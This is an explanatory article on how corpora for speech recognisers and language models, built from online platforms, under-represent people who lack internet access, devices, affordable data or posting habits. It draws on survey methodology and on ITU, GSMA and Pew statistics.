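# Who is missing from speech and text corpora built from online platforms

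## Platform data and what it means for a speaker to be missing

Developers train automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text, on recordings, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text. Both need more material than anyone could commission, so developers gather much of it from what people have already put online, such as videos, podcasts, comments, forum threads and web pages. People who post little or nothing are mostly absent from the resulting corpora. Who those people are depends partly on age, income, education, region and dialect.

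Suppose two women live in the same town. One uploads a cooking video every week. After three years, a public site holds about 150 recordings of her voice, some from a noisy kitchen and some from a quieter one, with captions she has mostly corrected herself. The other has a basic phone that only makes calls and sends texts. She may well talk more in a day than the first woman does, but she talks to her sister by phone, and nobody collects those calls.

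A speech recogniser trained on online videos can learn from a woman who posts cooking videos how she pronounces her vowels, which syllables she swallows when she is in a hurry and what she calls a frying pan. If another woman has only a basic phone and posts no videos, the recogniser can learn about her speech only from other people who talk as she does. If the two women are about the same age and went to the same school, the cooking videos may be an adequate substitute for recordings of her. They will be a poor one if she is forty years older, or grew up with a dialect whose speakers mostly own phones like hers. One missing person makes almost no difference to a model's accuracy, but the model does worse when the missing people talk like one another.

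Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, made a similar comparison between a Manhattan office worker with a smartphone, a Facebook account and a toll transponder on her windshield, and an underemployed man in Camden, New Jersey, who has no phone or computer, pays his bus fare in cash and goes online only at the public library. Lerman argued that the Camden man's absence is a "nonrandom, systemic omission" that a larger dataset does not correct. Enthusiasts for big data had assumed that errors in a very large dataset are random and cancel out.

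### Frames and gaps

A corpus is a collection of speech recordings or text assembled to train or test a model. Platform data is speech or text that people post on an online service and others collect in bulk. The remaining terms come from survey research, which had to deal with missing people long before online platforms existed.

A sampling frame is the list or place from which a collector draws a sample, and nobody outside it can be sampled. The part of the population outside the frame is the coverage gap. Pollsters use telephone lists or population registers as frames. For platform data, the frame is the platform itself, as Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) point out in *TED-On*, a framework for classifying errors in studies of online behaviour.

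The standard example of a bad sampling frame is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American presidential election, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik describes in his textbook *Bit by Bit*. The magazine mailed ballots to 10 million people, whose names it took mainly from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million ballots came back, and they pointed to a win for Alf Landon over President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. Telephones and cars were still expensive, so the frame overrepresented richer voters, who tended to favour Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. Platforms have both problems, because not everyone has an account and not everyone with an account speaks.

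Salganik distinguishes a mismatch between the frame and the population from the harm it causes. Leaving people out of the frame is harmless if they do not differ from the people in it on what is being studied, which for speech is how people talk.

From here on, sampling bias means a systematic difference between the people in a dataset and the population the dataset is supposed to represent. Survey methodologists often use the term more narrowly, for a procedure that gives some members of the frame a lower chance of selection than others. The broad sense covers both the *Digest*'s poor frame and its lopsided replies.

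### Missing from which population?

As *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) makes clear, calling a dataset representative means little until someone has named a target population, the attributes that matter and a way to measure the match. A group is under-represented when its share of a corpus is smaller than its share of a stated reference population, so whether it counts as under-represented can depend on which population is chosen.

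Suppose speakers of one regional variety contribute 4 per cent of the hours in an English speech corpus. (A variety is any systematic form of a language, including dialects and accents, with no ranking implied.) Suppose too that these speakers make up 8 per cent of their country's adults, 1 per cent of the world's English speakers and 4 per cent of the people who use a certain dictation app.

| Reference population | Group's share of it | Group's share of the corpus | Verdict |
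|---|---|---|---|
| The country's adults | 8% | 4% | Half its share |
| All speakers of the language | 1% | 4% | Four times its share |
| The app's users | 4% | 4% | Exact match |

All three verdicts are correct, and which one matters depends on what the model is for. A recogniser that transcribes emergency calls ought to be judged against the country's adults, or really against everyone in the country who can pick up a phone. The last row can mislead the app's maker, who will be tempted to use it. People whose speech the app misrecognises tend to give up on it, so their share of its users falls, and a corpus that matches the remaining users then looks complete.

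Whether a corpus is missing speakers depends on the population it is compared with. Fair-speech, a dataset for testing speech recognisers on different groups, holds 56 hours from 593 paid speakers, who give commands to a smart speaker and report their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. Few speech corpora have such full speaker metadata. Yet *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that it lacks children and old adults, the two age groups for which phonetics gives a reason to expect different error rates. This is not a gap if the reference population is working-age adults, but it is if the population is everyone who lives in a home with a smart speaker.

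*Representative* is also ambiguous. It can mean that a corpus matches the proportions of the population, or that it includes every kind of person. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace this ambiguity back to the nineteenth century. The difference matters for small groups. A group that forms half a per cent of the population gets five hours in a proportionate corpus of 1,000 hours, which may be far too little for a recogniser to learn from. A builder who cares about that group should collect more than its proportionate share.

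Since Jerzy Neyman's work in the 1930s, statisticians have accepted deliberately unbalanced samples, as long as the sampler knows each person's chance of selection and can correct for it afterwards. Platform data don't meet that condition, because nobody knows how likely a given person's voice is to end up on a video site. Corpus builders also can't solve the problem by matching the population on every characteristic at once, which Chasalow and Levy call analytically impossible. Matching characteristics separately can still leave people out, since a corpus with the right number of women and the right number of rural speakers may contain no rural women.

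### Absent, too few, or wrongly recorded

Fair-speech includes no children. It includes native speakers of Spanish, but their share is too small to read on the chart of its speakers. People often describe both groups as *missing*. They also use the word in a less obvious case, when a corpus includes a reasonable number of speakers from a group but misrepresents how they talk.

Transcripts can easily lose features of a person's speech. In African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use, a speaker can say "he working late" without "is." A transcriber who writes "he is working late" removes that grammatical feature from the record. Software can do similar harm. Programs that divide recordings into turns rely on the pause lengths of typical adult conversation. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026)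 reports that they cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, as if they had finished, and merge or drop the speech of children and people who talk over one another. A corpus prepared with such a program contains these speakers' words only in broken or incomplete form.

Counting by the hour or by the clip can also mislead. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a benchmark of audio and video from YouTube, counts demographics per test item and warns that these are not counts of people, since the same individuals recur. Town halls and courtroom proceedings raise the counts because many of the same people appear in successive segments. A corpus could meet its quota for a group with a few dozen people, most of them recorded in court.

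These situations need different repairs. Weighting means counting some items more than others so that group shares match a known population. It can help a group whose share is too small, but the results then depend heavily on a few speakers. It can't help an absent group, because there is nothing to weight. If the transcripts are wrong, adding weight or more hours transcribed the same way reinforces the error in the model.

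### The steps between a speaker and a corpus

Five things have to happen before a person's speech or writing enters a corpus of platform data. The person needs access, meaning a device and a connection that can carry what they want to post. They have to use the platform that a collector later picks. They have to post there publicly, because watching, reading and private messages leave nothing for a collector to take. The collector then has to gather the post, which rules about licence, language or keywords can prevent. Finally, the post has to pass the filters, which are the automatic rules and classifiers that decide which collected items stay.

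The idea that people are lost at each stage of online participation comes from research on who edits Wikipedia. In *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities*, Shaw and Hargittai (2018) proposed that a contributor must have heard of the site, visited it, learned that anyone can edit it and then edited it. When a corpus is built from a platform, the collector's decisions add a final stage.

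People can be lost at different steps of data collection, and the resulting corpus may not show which step lost them. Sen and colleagues observe that a person whom a platform discourages from posting is practically indistinguishable from one who never joined. Choosing which content to collect can also exclude people. Sen and colleagues give the example of a search for posts about the US president, which may miss teenagers because they use other words for him. Collecting too little is harder to fix than collecting too much, because it means going back to collect again rather than discarding the excess. The collection rule for SONIC-O1 is at least known, since the benchmark uses openly licensed English-language YouTube videos on chosen topics. It leans moderately towards male-presenting speakers and people over 40, which probably reflects who appears in such videos.

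### What the models take from the data

Developers usually train a speech recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts. A training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output for each recording is close to the transcript. The recogniser learns which sounds go with which words, and which words tend to follow one another. A language model learns only which words tend to follow one another. It is trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, so it treats common sequences as likely and rare ones as unlikely.

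A speech recogniser can be biased against a dialect without anyone writing a rule against it. If "he's working" appears in the transcripts ten thousand times and "he working" appears twice, the recogniser's statistics will favour the first even when a speaker has said the second. Pronunciation is even harder to separate out. An editor can delete a word from a text, but, as Lin and colleagues explain, a speech signal fuses the words with the speaker's accent, identity and mood. A recogniser therefore always receives words in somebody's accent.

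The usual measure of how well it copes is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a speaker says "she has been working late at the shop all week" and the recogniser returns "she has been walking late at shop all the week", it has substituted *walking* for *working*, deleted *the* before *shop* and inserted *the* before *week*. Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30 per cent. All three errors count equally, although only the first changes what she was doing. Because insertions count as errors, a bad enough transcript can score above 100 per cent.

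WER has two weaknesses that matter for missing speakers. The first is that it compares the recogniser's output with a human transcript, which may differ from the words actually spoken. If the transcriber has tidied "he working late" into "he is working late", a recogniser that returns exactly what the man said has one deletion in four words, a WER of 25 per cent. The second is that WER covers only the speakers in the test recordings. The woman with the basic phone is not among them, so the published rate stays the same however badly the recogniser handles her speech.

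### Where the concern came from

Social scientists were the first to raise the problem, in research on society rather than speech. danah boyd and Kate Crawford circulated *Six Provocations for Big Data* in 2011 and published it the next year as *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). They rejected the 2008 claim by Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Twitter was the favourite data source at the time, and they explained why a collection of tweets does not represent "people". Some users have several accounts, some accounts have several users, and some accounts are bots. By Twitter's own figures, 40 per cent of active users signed in just to read. Researchers could not see private tweets, and most saw only a small stream of the public ones, selected by a method that Twitter had not explained.

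Education Week (2013) reported another of Crawford's examples, this one from outside social media. Boston's Street Bump project used drivers' smartphones to detect potholes, so it found them where people had smartphones, mostly in the wealthier parts of the city.

The communication scholar Eszter Hargittai (2015), in *Is Bigger Always Better?*, treated social network sites as sampling frames and used survey data to show that people do not join them at random. In a blog post a year later, Hargittai added that cheaper broadband would not close the gap by itself, because worries about data theft and a lack of internet skills are also barriers. In a long review, *Social Data*, Olteanu and colleagues (2019) sorted the problems with such data by where they arise, from the platform's population through to the analysis, and stressed that a dataset is biased relative to some other population or source.

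Salganik's *Bit by Bit* argues that unrepresentative data can be good for comparisons within the sample. John Snow's cholera study of the 1850s compared the customers of two London water companies. They were not a random sample of Londoners, but the comparison was still strong evidence that dirty water spread the disease. The same data could not show how common cholera was across the city. Similarly, a linguist can learn a good deal from comparing two groups of people who post videos. Selling the general public a speech recogniser trained on those videos is closer to making the city-wide claim, because its maker assumes that people who post sound enough like people who don't.

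The argument has since become a large part of speech research. Lin and colleagues draw on more than 400 studies of fairness in speech technology and identify training corpora that favour prestigious varieties as one way social prejudice gets into a recogniser. The errors can be serious in medicine, where dictation software makes more mistakes with accented speech, and mistakes in dictated notes include wrong drug names and doses.

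## Who can get online, and with what device

A speaker first needs internet access, and most people now have it. *Facts and Figures 2026*, the annual report published in November by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 6.3 billion people were online, or 76 per cent of the world's population (ITU, 2026). The other 2 billion post nothing themselves, so a corpus of platform data can include their voices only if somebody else records them and uploads the recording, as when a grandson films his grandmother telling a story.

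### Who the 2 billion are

Whether someone is online depends far more on their country than on their sex, their age or whether they live in a town. The last column below divides the lower rate by the higher one, showing how far access alone would skew a corpus if everyone online contributed the same amount of speech.

| Groups compared | Higher rate of internet use | Lower rate | Lower divided by higher |
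|---|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% | 32% | 0.34 |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% | 63% | 0.77 |
| People aged 15 to 24 and everyone else | 86% | 74% | 0.86 |
| Men and women | 79% | 74% | 0.94 |

On these figures, if access were the only difference between groups, a corpus would contain 94 minutes of speech per woman for every 100 per man, a gap that would hardly affect a speech recogniser. It would contain only 34 minutes per person in low-income countries for every 100 per person in high-income ones. The age comparison is less useful than it looks, because "everyone else" includes both toddlers and ninety-year-olds.

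The low-income figure is also uncertain. A year earlier, ITU put it at 23 per cent. The nine-point rise since then may partly reflect revisions, because ITU updates its past estimates when better data come in. It has already raised its estimate of internet users worldwide in 2025 from 6 billion to 6.1 billion.

A speech recogniser can learn a language from thousands of speakers, and the third of a poor country's population that is online includes far more than that. But those who are online are more likely than the rest to be young, urban and male, and these gaps compound. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), a statement from the mobile operators' trade body, reports that the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in towns. In Sub-Saharan Africa, according to ITWeb, rural women are 34 per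 cent less likely than rural men to use mobile internet, compared with 21 per cent in cities.

Dialectologists have traditionally sought out older country people with little schooling, because they tend to keep the most local forms of speech. They are also the people least likely to be online. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites a national survey in Bangladesh that found 36.5 per cent of rural people using the internet, against 71.4 per cent in urban areas. A sampling frame for Bengali based on online platforms therefore leaves out nearly two-thirds of the country's rural people.

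Few people who are offline lack mobile coverage. The ITU estimates that about 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, and GSMA (2025) counted 3.1 billion people who had mobile internet coverage but didn't use it. People in low- and middle-income countries most often report the price of a handset as a barrier, followed by literacy and digital skills. Lack of family approval is another barrier, mostly for women. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) reports GSMA survey results for Pakistanis who know about mobile internet but don't use it. Reading and writing difficulties were the main reason for 32 per cent of both women and men, while lack of family approval was the main reason for 17 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men.

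People who can't read have more to gain than most from a phone that understands speech, but they are among the least likely to have contributed recordings used to train speech recognisers.

### Other people's phones

Counts of internet users include people who borrow a phone. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) defines a mobile internet user as anyone who has gone online on a mobile phone at least once in the last three months, whoever owns the phone. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge* reports GSMA's count of 4.7 billion people who use mobile internet on their own device and another 710 million who get online through shared phones, so about one mobile internet user in eight uses a shared phone.

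In Pakistan, the gender gap in mobile internet use is much wider when people who rely on borrowed phones are left out. The overall gap fell from 25 per cent to 8 per cent in a single year, and in 2025, 53 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men used mobile internet. But 28 per cent of the women who used it owned no internet-enabled phone, against 4 per cent of the men. That leaves about 38 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men who go online with a phone of their own, so women are still nearly a third less likely than men to do so.

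Among Pakistani women who use mobile internet, 94 per cent of those who own a suitable phone go online every day, compared with 48 per cent of those who rely on somebody else's. Some 29 per cent of all women users and 17 per cent of men users said that sharing a phone kept them from using the internet more.

A borrowed phone is less suited to posting than to looking something up. Recording a video takes time alone with the phone, and publishing one requires an account, which on a shared phone may well belong to a husband or son. In describing the survey, Hussain mentions lost privacy and convenience as drawbacks of sharing, and the effect on posting is an inference from that. If the inference is right, corpus builders who take a speaker's sex or age from the account profile will also sometimes record the wrong person's.

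Household statistics can also hide device sharing. Roy and Roy point out that a household with one smartphone can count as connected when only the person holding the phone is connected.

The kind of phone also matters, because a basic phone has a microphone but no practical way to publish what it records. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) notes that some people own internet phones with older technology that limits what they can do online. Across low- and middle-income countries, 73 per cent of men and 64 per cent of women own a smartphone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. ITWeb puts the figure for women in Sub-Saharan Africa at 34 per cent.

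### Why uploading costs more than watching

Posting may still be expensive for someone who has her own smartphone. A video platform stores each upload in several sizes and can send a small one to a viewer with a weak connection, but the person uploading has to send the file her phone recorded unless she or her app shrinks it first.

Suppose a phone records video at 8 megabits (one megabyte) per second, a plausible rate for ordinary high definition. Suppose also that a viewer on a small screen watches a version at half a megabit per second, and that an audio recording of speech needs 64 kilobits per second. The last column shows how far a monthly allowance of 2 gigabytes (GB) would go.

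| Activity | Data for ten minutes | What 2 GB covers |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a low-resolution video | 37.5 MB | About 9 hours |
| Uploading the video as recorded | 600 MB | About 33 minutes |
| Uploading speech as audio only | 4.8 MB | About 69 hours |

On these assumptions, posting a video takes sixteen times as much data as watching one. The woman who uploads a cooking video every week would send about 2.4 GB a month if each video ran for ten minutes. That is 12 per cent of the 20 GB a month that the average mobile broadband subscription carries in high-income countries, and 71 per cent of the 3.4 GB it carries in low-income countries. These averages measure what people use, so she could exceed them if she had the money to buy more data.

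Mobile data is expensive relative to income in the poorest countries. According to ITU, the median price of a data-only mobile plan with at least 2 GB a month was 1.2 per cent of average monthly income worldwide in 2026, and 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. If a plan there includes only 2 GB, uploading one ten-minute video costs about 1.8 per cent of a month's average income, and watching it costs about 0.1 per cent. A plan takes a larger share of income from poorer people, and ITU finds wide gaps between average earners and the poorest 40 per cent. Taxes can add to the cost. Roy and Roy report that Bangladesh raised a supplementary duty on mobile data from 3 per cent in the 2016 financial year to 23 per cent in 2024.

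A home connection removes most of this difficulty. Fixed lines carry nearly five times as much traffic as mobile networks, partly because phones on home Wi-Fi use them, according to ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025). Even in low- and middle-income economies, a fixed subscription carries 248 to 310 GB a month, so four cooking videos would use only a small share of it. But ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) reports only 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people in low-income countries, compared with 39 in high-income ones. In low-income countries, a subscription costs more than a quarter of the average income (ITU, 2025).

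Speed is a separate limit from price. The World Bank puts typical internet speed at 143 megabits per second in high-income countries and below 25 in low-income and lower-middle-income ones. Most mobile connections send data more slowly than they receive it. At an upload speed of 2 megabits per second, the ten-minute video takes 40 minutes to send, and the phone has to hold its signal throughout or resume after a break. At 20 megabits per second, it takes four minutes. A viewer needs only half a megabit per second and can start watching almost at once.

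These costs are calculated from assumed rates, and the conclusion that they keep people from posting is an inference. ITU's traffic totals don't separate uploads from downloads, so they can't show whether it is right. Some evidence points against it. Among Pakistani women who use mobile internet, 68 per cent make video calls every week, more than do anything else the survey asked about. A video call sends live pictures and sound, though compressed much more than a recorded file. Many of these women therefore have connections that can carry their voices, but they use them for private calls.

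The table also suggests that cost should affect some kinds of platform data more than others. A voice recording is about a hundredth the size of a video of the same length, and a written comment is smaller still. If data prices do keep people from posting, a speech corpus built from videos should miss more poor speakers than one built from audio uploads. Text corpora should miss the fewest for this reason, though they exclude people who can't write. Access isn't the only limit on text, since Roy and Roy attribute the scarcity of Bengali on the web mainly to the economics of publishing and a lack of investment. Posting also takes skill, and ITU finds that skills in creating content lag behind skills in communicating, especially in low- and middle-income economies.

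### Where nearly everyone has a smartphone

In rich countries access explains much less. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, reports that 91 per cent own a smartphone. The share is 97 per cent among people under 30 and 79 per cent among those aged 65 and over. It is 80 per cent in households with incomes under $30,000 and 98 per cent in those with $100,000 or more. Fourteen per cent of people aged 65 and over own a mobile phone that isn't a smartphone, compared with 1 per cent of those under 30.

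Pew also counts smartphone-only users, who own a smartphone but have no broadband subscription at home. The home broadband figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). The last column is the share with neither home broadband nor a smartphone, calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100, so it includes the few who didn't answer.

| US adults, 2026 | Home broadband | Smartphone only | Neither |
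|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| $30,000 to $69,999 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| $70,000 to $99,999 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| $100,000 or more | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 30 to 49 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 50 to 64 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 71% | 16% | 13% |

People with lower incomes are more likely both to rely on a phone alone and to have no connection at all. Age follows a different pattern, with adults under 30 the most likely to rely on a phone alone and older people the most likely to have nothing. In the poorest households, about 14 per cent have neither kind of connection, but only about 9 per cent say they don't use the internet. The other 5 per cent or so presumably go online somewhere else, as the man in Camden does at his public library.

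Young Americans show that lacking home broadband doesn't keep people off the internet. In Pew's 2025 survey, 63 per cent of adults under 30 said they were online almost constantly, against 14 per cent of those aged 65 and over (McClain and Bishop 2026, *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*). Income made a smaller difference, with 34 per cent of the poorest group and 50 per cent of the richest online that much. American phone plans also provide far more data for a given share of income than those in the least developed countries, so data limits restrict uploading less, even for people who have only a phone.

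The gaps in basic access were much wider a decade ago. Internet use among adults in households earning under $30,000 rose from 76 per cent in 2015 to 91 per cent in 2026, and among people aged 65 and over it rose from 63 to 89 per cent. Home broadband in the poorest households rose less, from about 45 to 57 per cent.

Some of this narrowing may come from changes in how Pew ran its surveys. It surveyed by telephone until 2021 and by web and post in 2023, and internet use among the over-65s rose from 75 to 88 per cent between those two surveys. The income brackets changed at the same time, and $30,000 buys less than it did in 2015. But a change this large is unlikely to come from method alone, and the newer surveys gave results very similar to one another.

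Dividing one group's internet use by another's, as in the table of world figures, gives a limit on how much of a gap in a corpus access can explain. In 2015 an American aged 65 or over was 0.65 times as likely to be online as one under 30. In 2026 the ratio is 0.90. Suppose an auditor finds that a new collection of American videos has a tenth as much speech per head from the older group as from the younger. Access accounts for the fall from 1 to 0.9, or perhaps to 0.8 if the speaker needs a smartphone, and something else must explain the rest. Similarly, internet use is 93 per cent among Black adults and 97 per cent among White adults, a difference far too small to explain the absence of AAL from a corpus.

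Past gaps in internet access still affect new corpora because old posts stay in a platform's archive. A collector who gathers a whole archive in 2026 gets the uploads of 2015 along with this year's. Someone who first went online in 2023, at age 70, has had three years to upload recordings, compared with sixteen for a neighbour who started in 2010.

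## Which platforms people use and who posts

People with low incomes are slightly less likely than others to be online, but the gap does not widen for all of them at every later step towards a corpus, because some are more likely than people with higher incomes to use certain platforms.

The figures below are the percentages of US adults who ever use each platform. They come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), which uses the same survey of 5,511 adults as the 2026 smartphone figures.

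| Platform | Income under $30,000 | $100,000 or more | High school or less | College graduate | Aged 18 to 29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 77 | 90 | 77 | 90 | 95 | 65 |
| Facebook | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 59 |
| TikTok | 44 | 29 | 43 | 28 | 65 | 11 |
| Reddit | 16 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 40 | 6 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 14 | 24 | 14 | 22 | 31 | 7 |

American adults in the poorest households are one and a half times as likely as those in the richest to use TikTok, which carries mostly short videos, but less than half as likely to use Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. College graduates are three times as likely as people who stopped at high school to use Reddit, but much less likely to use TikTok. Richer and better-educated people are slightly more likely to use YouTube, while Facebook use hardly varies with income or education. If every user posted equally,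 poor Americans would be overrepresented in a speech corpus built from TikTok and heavily underrepresented in a text corpus built from Reddit.

For nine of the eleven platforms in the survey, adults aged 65 and over are less likely to be users than adults under 30. The exceptions are Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, and Truth Social, a small network that only 4 per cent of adults use.

### Combining platforms

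Taking data from several platforms may not make a corpus representative of the population. Suppose half of a corpus comes from TikTok and half from Reddit, and every user of each site contributes the same amount. Among adults, 37 per cent use TikTok and 25 per cent use Reddit. Dividing a group's rate of use by the rate for all adults gives the group's share of the site's users relative to its share of the adult population. A result of 1 means the two shares are equal.

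| Group | TikTok | Reddit | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.78 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Combining TikTok and Reddit closes most of the income gap, because TikTok overrepresents poor people and Reddit underrepresents them. Older people still have about a quarter of their proportional share, since both sites underrepresent them. The income gap also remains within each type of data, because TikTok supplies speech and Reddit supplies writing. A speech recogniser trained on the TikTok half would still have data from too many poor people, and a language model trained on the Reddit half would still have data from too few.

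The survey tables also break down use by one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how many low-income people over 65 use TikTok. There can't be many, since only 11 per cent of all people over 65 use it. The low-income speakers in a TikTok corpus are probably mostly young.

Taking data from many platforms reintroduces a bias toward better-off people, because they use more platforms. In *Potential Biases in Big Data* (2018), Hargittai analyzed survey data from a national sample of American adults and found that people of higher socioeconomic status were more likely to be on several social network sites, and that people with better internet skills were more likely to use such sites.

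The 2026 figures fit Hargittai's finding about status. Adults in households with incomes under $30,000 use an average of 3.4 of the eleven platforms, and those in households at $100,000 or more use 4.4, calculated by adding up each group's percentages across the platforms. LinkedIn accounts for about a quarter of the difference. Age matters much more, with people under 30 using an average of 5.2 platforms and people aged 65 and over using 2.3. People who use more platforms have more chances of being included in a corpus.

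Hargittai's 2015 study makes it less likely that internet skills are simply a sign of good access. According to Northwestern University's *Big Data*, the study used a nationally representative Pew sample and Hargittai's own survey, which followed a group of educated, well-connected young adults for several years. Even in that group, use of Twitter and the blogging site Tumblr varied with socioeconomic background, and people's internet skills were associated with the sites they used several years later. Skill may partly reflect interest or free time, which a survey of this kind can't fully separate from it.

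### How platform use changes

A platform's users can change quickly. In 2023, 26 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans used X. By 2025, the figures were 19 and 24 per cent, according to *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park 2025). A corpus that spans a decade of posts mixes several different sets of users, though a change in users' party affiliation is not the same as a change in their dialects.

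Differences in access were too small to explain a shortage of African American Language (AAL) in a corpus, and differences in platform use make it harder to explain. According to Pew Research Center, 51 per cent of Black adults use TikTok, compared with 30 per cent of White adults, while the two groups use YouTube and Reddit at almost the same rates. If a corpus of American TikTok videos contains little AAL, the likely reason is that AAL speakers posted little, or that their videos were missed in collection or filtered out.

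Counting everyone who ever uses a platform also hides how often they use it. Gottfried and Park asked 5,123 adults about daily use in a separate survey in early 2025. The income gap on YouTube reversed, with 53 per cent of lower-income adults and 43 per cent of upper-income adults visiting every day. Men and women are almost equally likely to use YouTube at all, but 58 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women used it daily. Among people under 30, 66 per cent did so, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

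In daily use, people still mostly watch rather than post, so a researcher who wants to know whose voices are on a platform has to look at who posts.

### Who posts on TikTok

*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater 2024), a Pew study, matched survey answers to real accounts. In August 2023, Pew surveyed 2,745 American adults who used TikTok and asked for their usernames. Of these, 996 agreed to share them, and 869 of those had a valid account of their own. A program then collected publicly visible information from those accounts, including videos.

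Of the users, 48 per cent had never posted a video, and only 40 per cent had any public videos. The most active quarter had posted 98 per cent of all the public videos. In a group of 1,000 users with 10,000 public videos, the most active 250 users would have posted 9,800 of them and the other 750 would have posted 200.

| Users | Public videos | Videos per person |
|---|---|---|
| The 250 most active | 9,800 | About 39 |
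| The next 150 | 200 | 1 or 2 |
| The other 600 | 0 | 0 |

Participation bias is the skew that arises when some users of a platform post far more than others. It can distort a corpus even when heavy posters come equally from every group, because chance determines how many members of a small group are among them. Suppose 20 of a platform's 1,000 users speak a particular dialect and are as likely as anyone else to post heavily. On average, five of them will be among the 250 most active users. About one time in eleven, two or fewer will be, and almost all of the corpus's examples of the dialect will come from a couple of people.

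Bestvater's data don't support the idea that heavy posters come disproportionately from some groups, or that people with more education and confidence post more. Of users without a degree, 54 per cent had ever posted, compared with 46 per cent of graduates. The figures were 53 per cent for women and 48 per cent for men. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A sample of 869 is too small to show that the groups are equal. The margins of error are 7.5 points for users without a degree and 8.6 for graduates, so the margin on the difference between them is about 11 points. The true gap could therefore be from about 19 points in favour of people without degrees to about 3 points in favour of graduates, which makes a large graduate lead unlikely. The gap between men and women is even less certain, because only 263 men gave usable accounts.

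Age is a partial exception. Users aged 18 to 34 were no more likely to have posted than the average user, at 52 per cent. The figure was 60 per cent among those aged 35 to 49 and 39 per cent among those aged 50 and over, a statistically significant difference.

Multiplying the 2026 rates of TikTok use by these posting rates gives a rough idea of who could be in a TikTok corpus. About 23 per cent of adults without a degree would have posted a video, against 13 per cent of graduates. By age, the figures would be about 34 per cent of adults under 30 and 4 per cent of those aged 65 and over, if the posting rates for the broader age bands hold for these narrower ones. Older Americans would then be about an eighth as likely as young ones to have posted. The auditor in the earlier example found a tenth as much speech per head from older people, and this difference in posting would explain most of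 that gap if the videos came from TikTok and older posters uploaded as much as young ones.

Two-thirds of the TikTok users in the survey are missing from the account data, mostly because they declined to share a username. People who share their accounts with researchers may also be more willing to show videos to strangers. If so, the true share of posters is lower. Bestvater weighted the sample to match all TikTok users on age, education and other characteristics, but that can't correct for a difference in willingness to share. The study also compares groups by whether someone had *ever* posted. The typical poster had put up only six public videos, and the makeup of a corpus depends most on who the heavy posters are. A quarter of users could match all users on education and still have a few graduates making most of the videos.

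Profiles are a poor way to find out who users are. Seventy per cent of TikTok users had left their bio blank, as had just over half of those who post. A collector who wants to record a speaker's age or home region usually has to rely on the video alone.

### Who talks about what

Participation also varies with the subject. At Dartmouth College, Neeti Pokhriyal, Soroush Vosoughi and Benjamin Valentino built a model that estimates participation bias one topic at a time. According to Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media*, the model combines social media posts and representative surveys on a topic to estimate what kinds of people took part in the online discussion. Participation bias is the difference between that estimate and the platform's actual membership.

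A simplified version shows how such an inference can work. Suppose surveys find that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women favour a policy, and that 55 per cent of the people posting about it are in favour. If men make up a share *m* of those people, then

0.6*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 0.55

which gives *m* = 0.75. If only half of the platform's users are men, the discussion over-represents them by 25 percentage points.

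The researchers applied their model to the debate about gun control on Twitter, using surveys by NPR, Newshour and Marist among others. At the time, Twitter had equal proportions of men and women, and its users leaned Democratic. They estimated that men and Republicans were overrepresented in the debate relative to their share of Twitter users.

The simplified version works only if men who post hold the same views as men in the surveys. If men who post favor the policy more than other men do, the calculation will overestimate how many men post. A model that uses more information may be less affected, but any method that infers who is posting from the opinions posted needs a similar assumption.

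The topics a collector chooses for a speech corpus affect whose voices it includes. A search for videos about gun control will return a different mix of speakers from a search for recipes, even on the same platform in the same week. The Dartmouth model usually can't measure this difference because it requires survey data, which are seldom available for topics such as recipes.

### Private channels

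Much of what people say online reaches only people they know. They send messages and voice notes, talk in closed groups, and post videos that only friends can see. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipients can read or hear them.

In Bestvater's sample of TikTok users, 52 per cent had posted but only 40 per cent had anything public, so a collector would miss nearly a quarter of the people who had posted. The true share may be higher, because Bestvater could detect a private video only if somebody had liked it.

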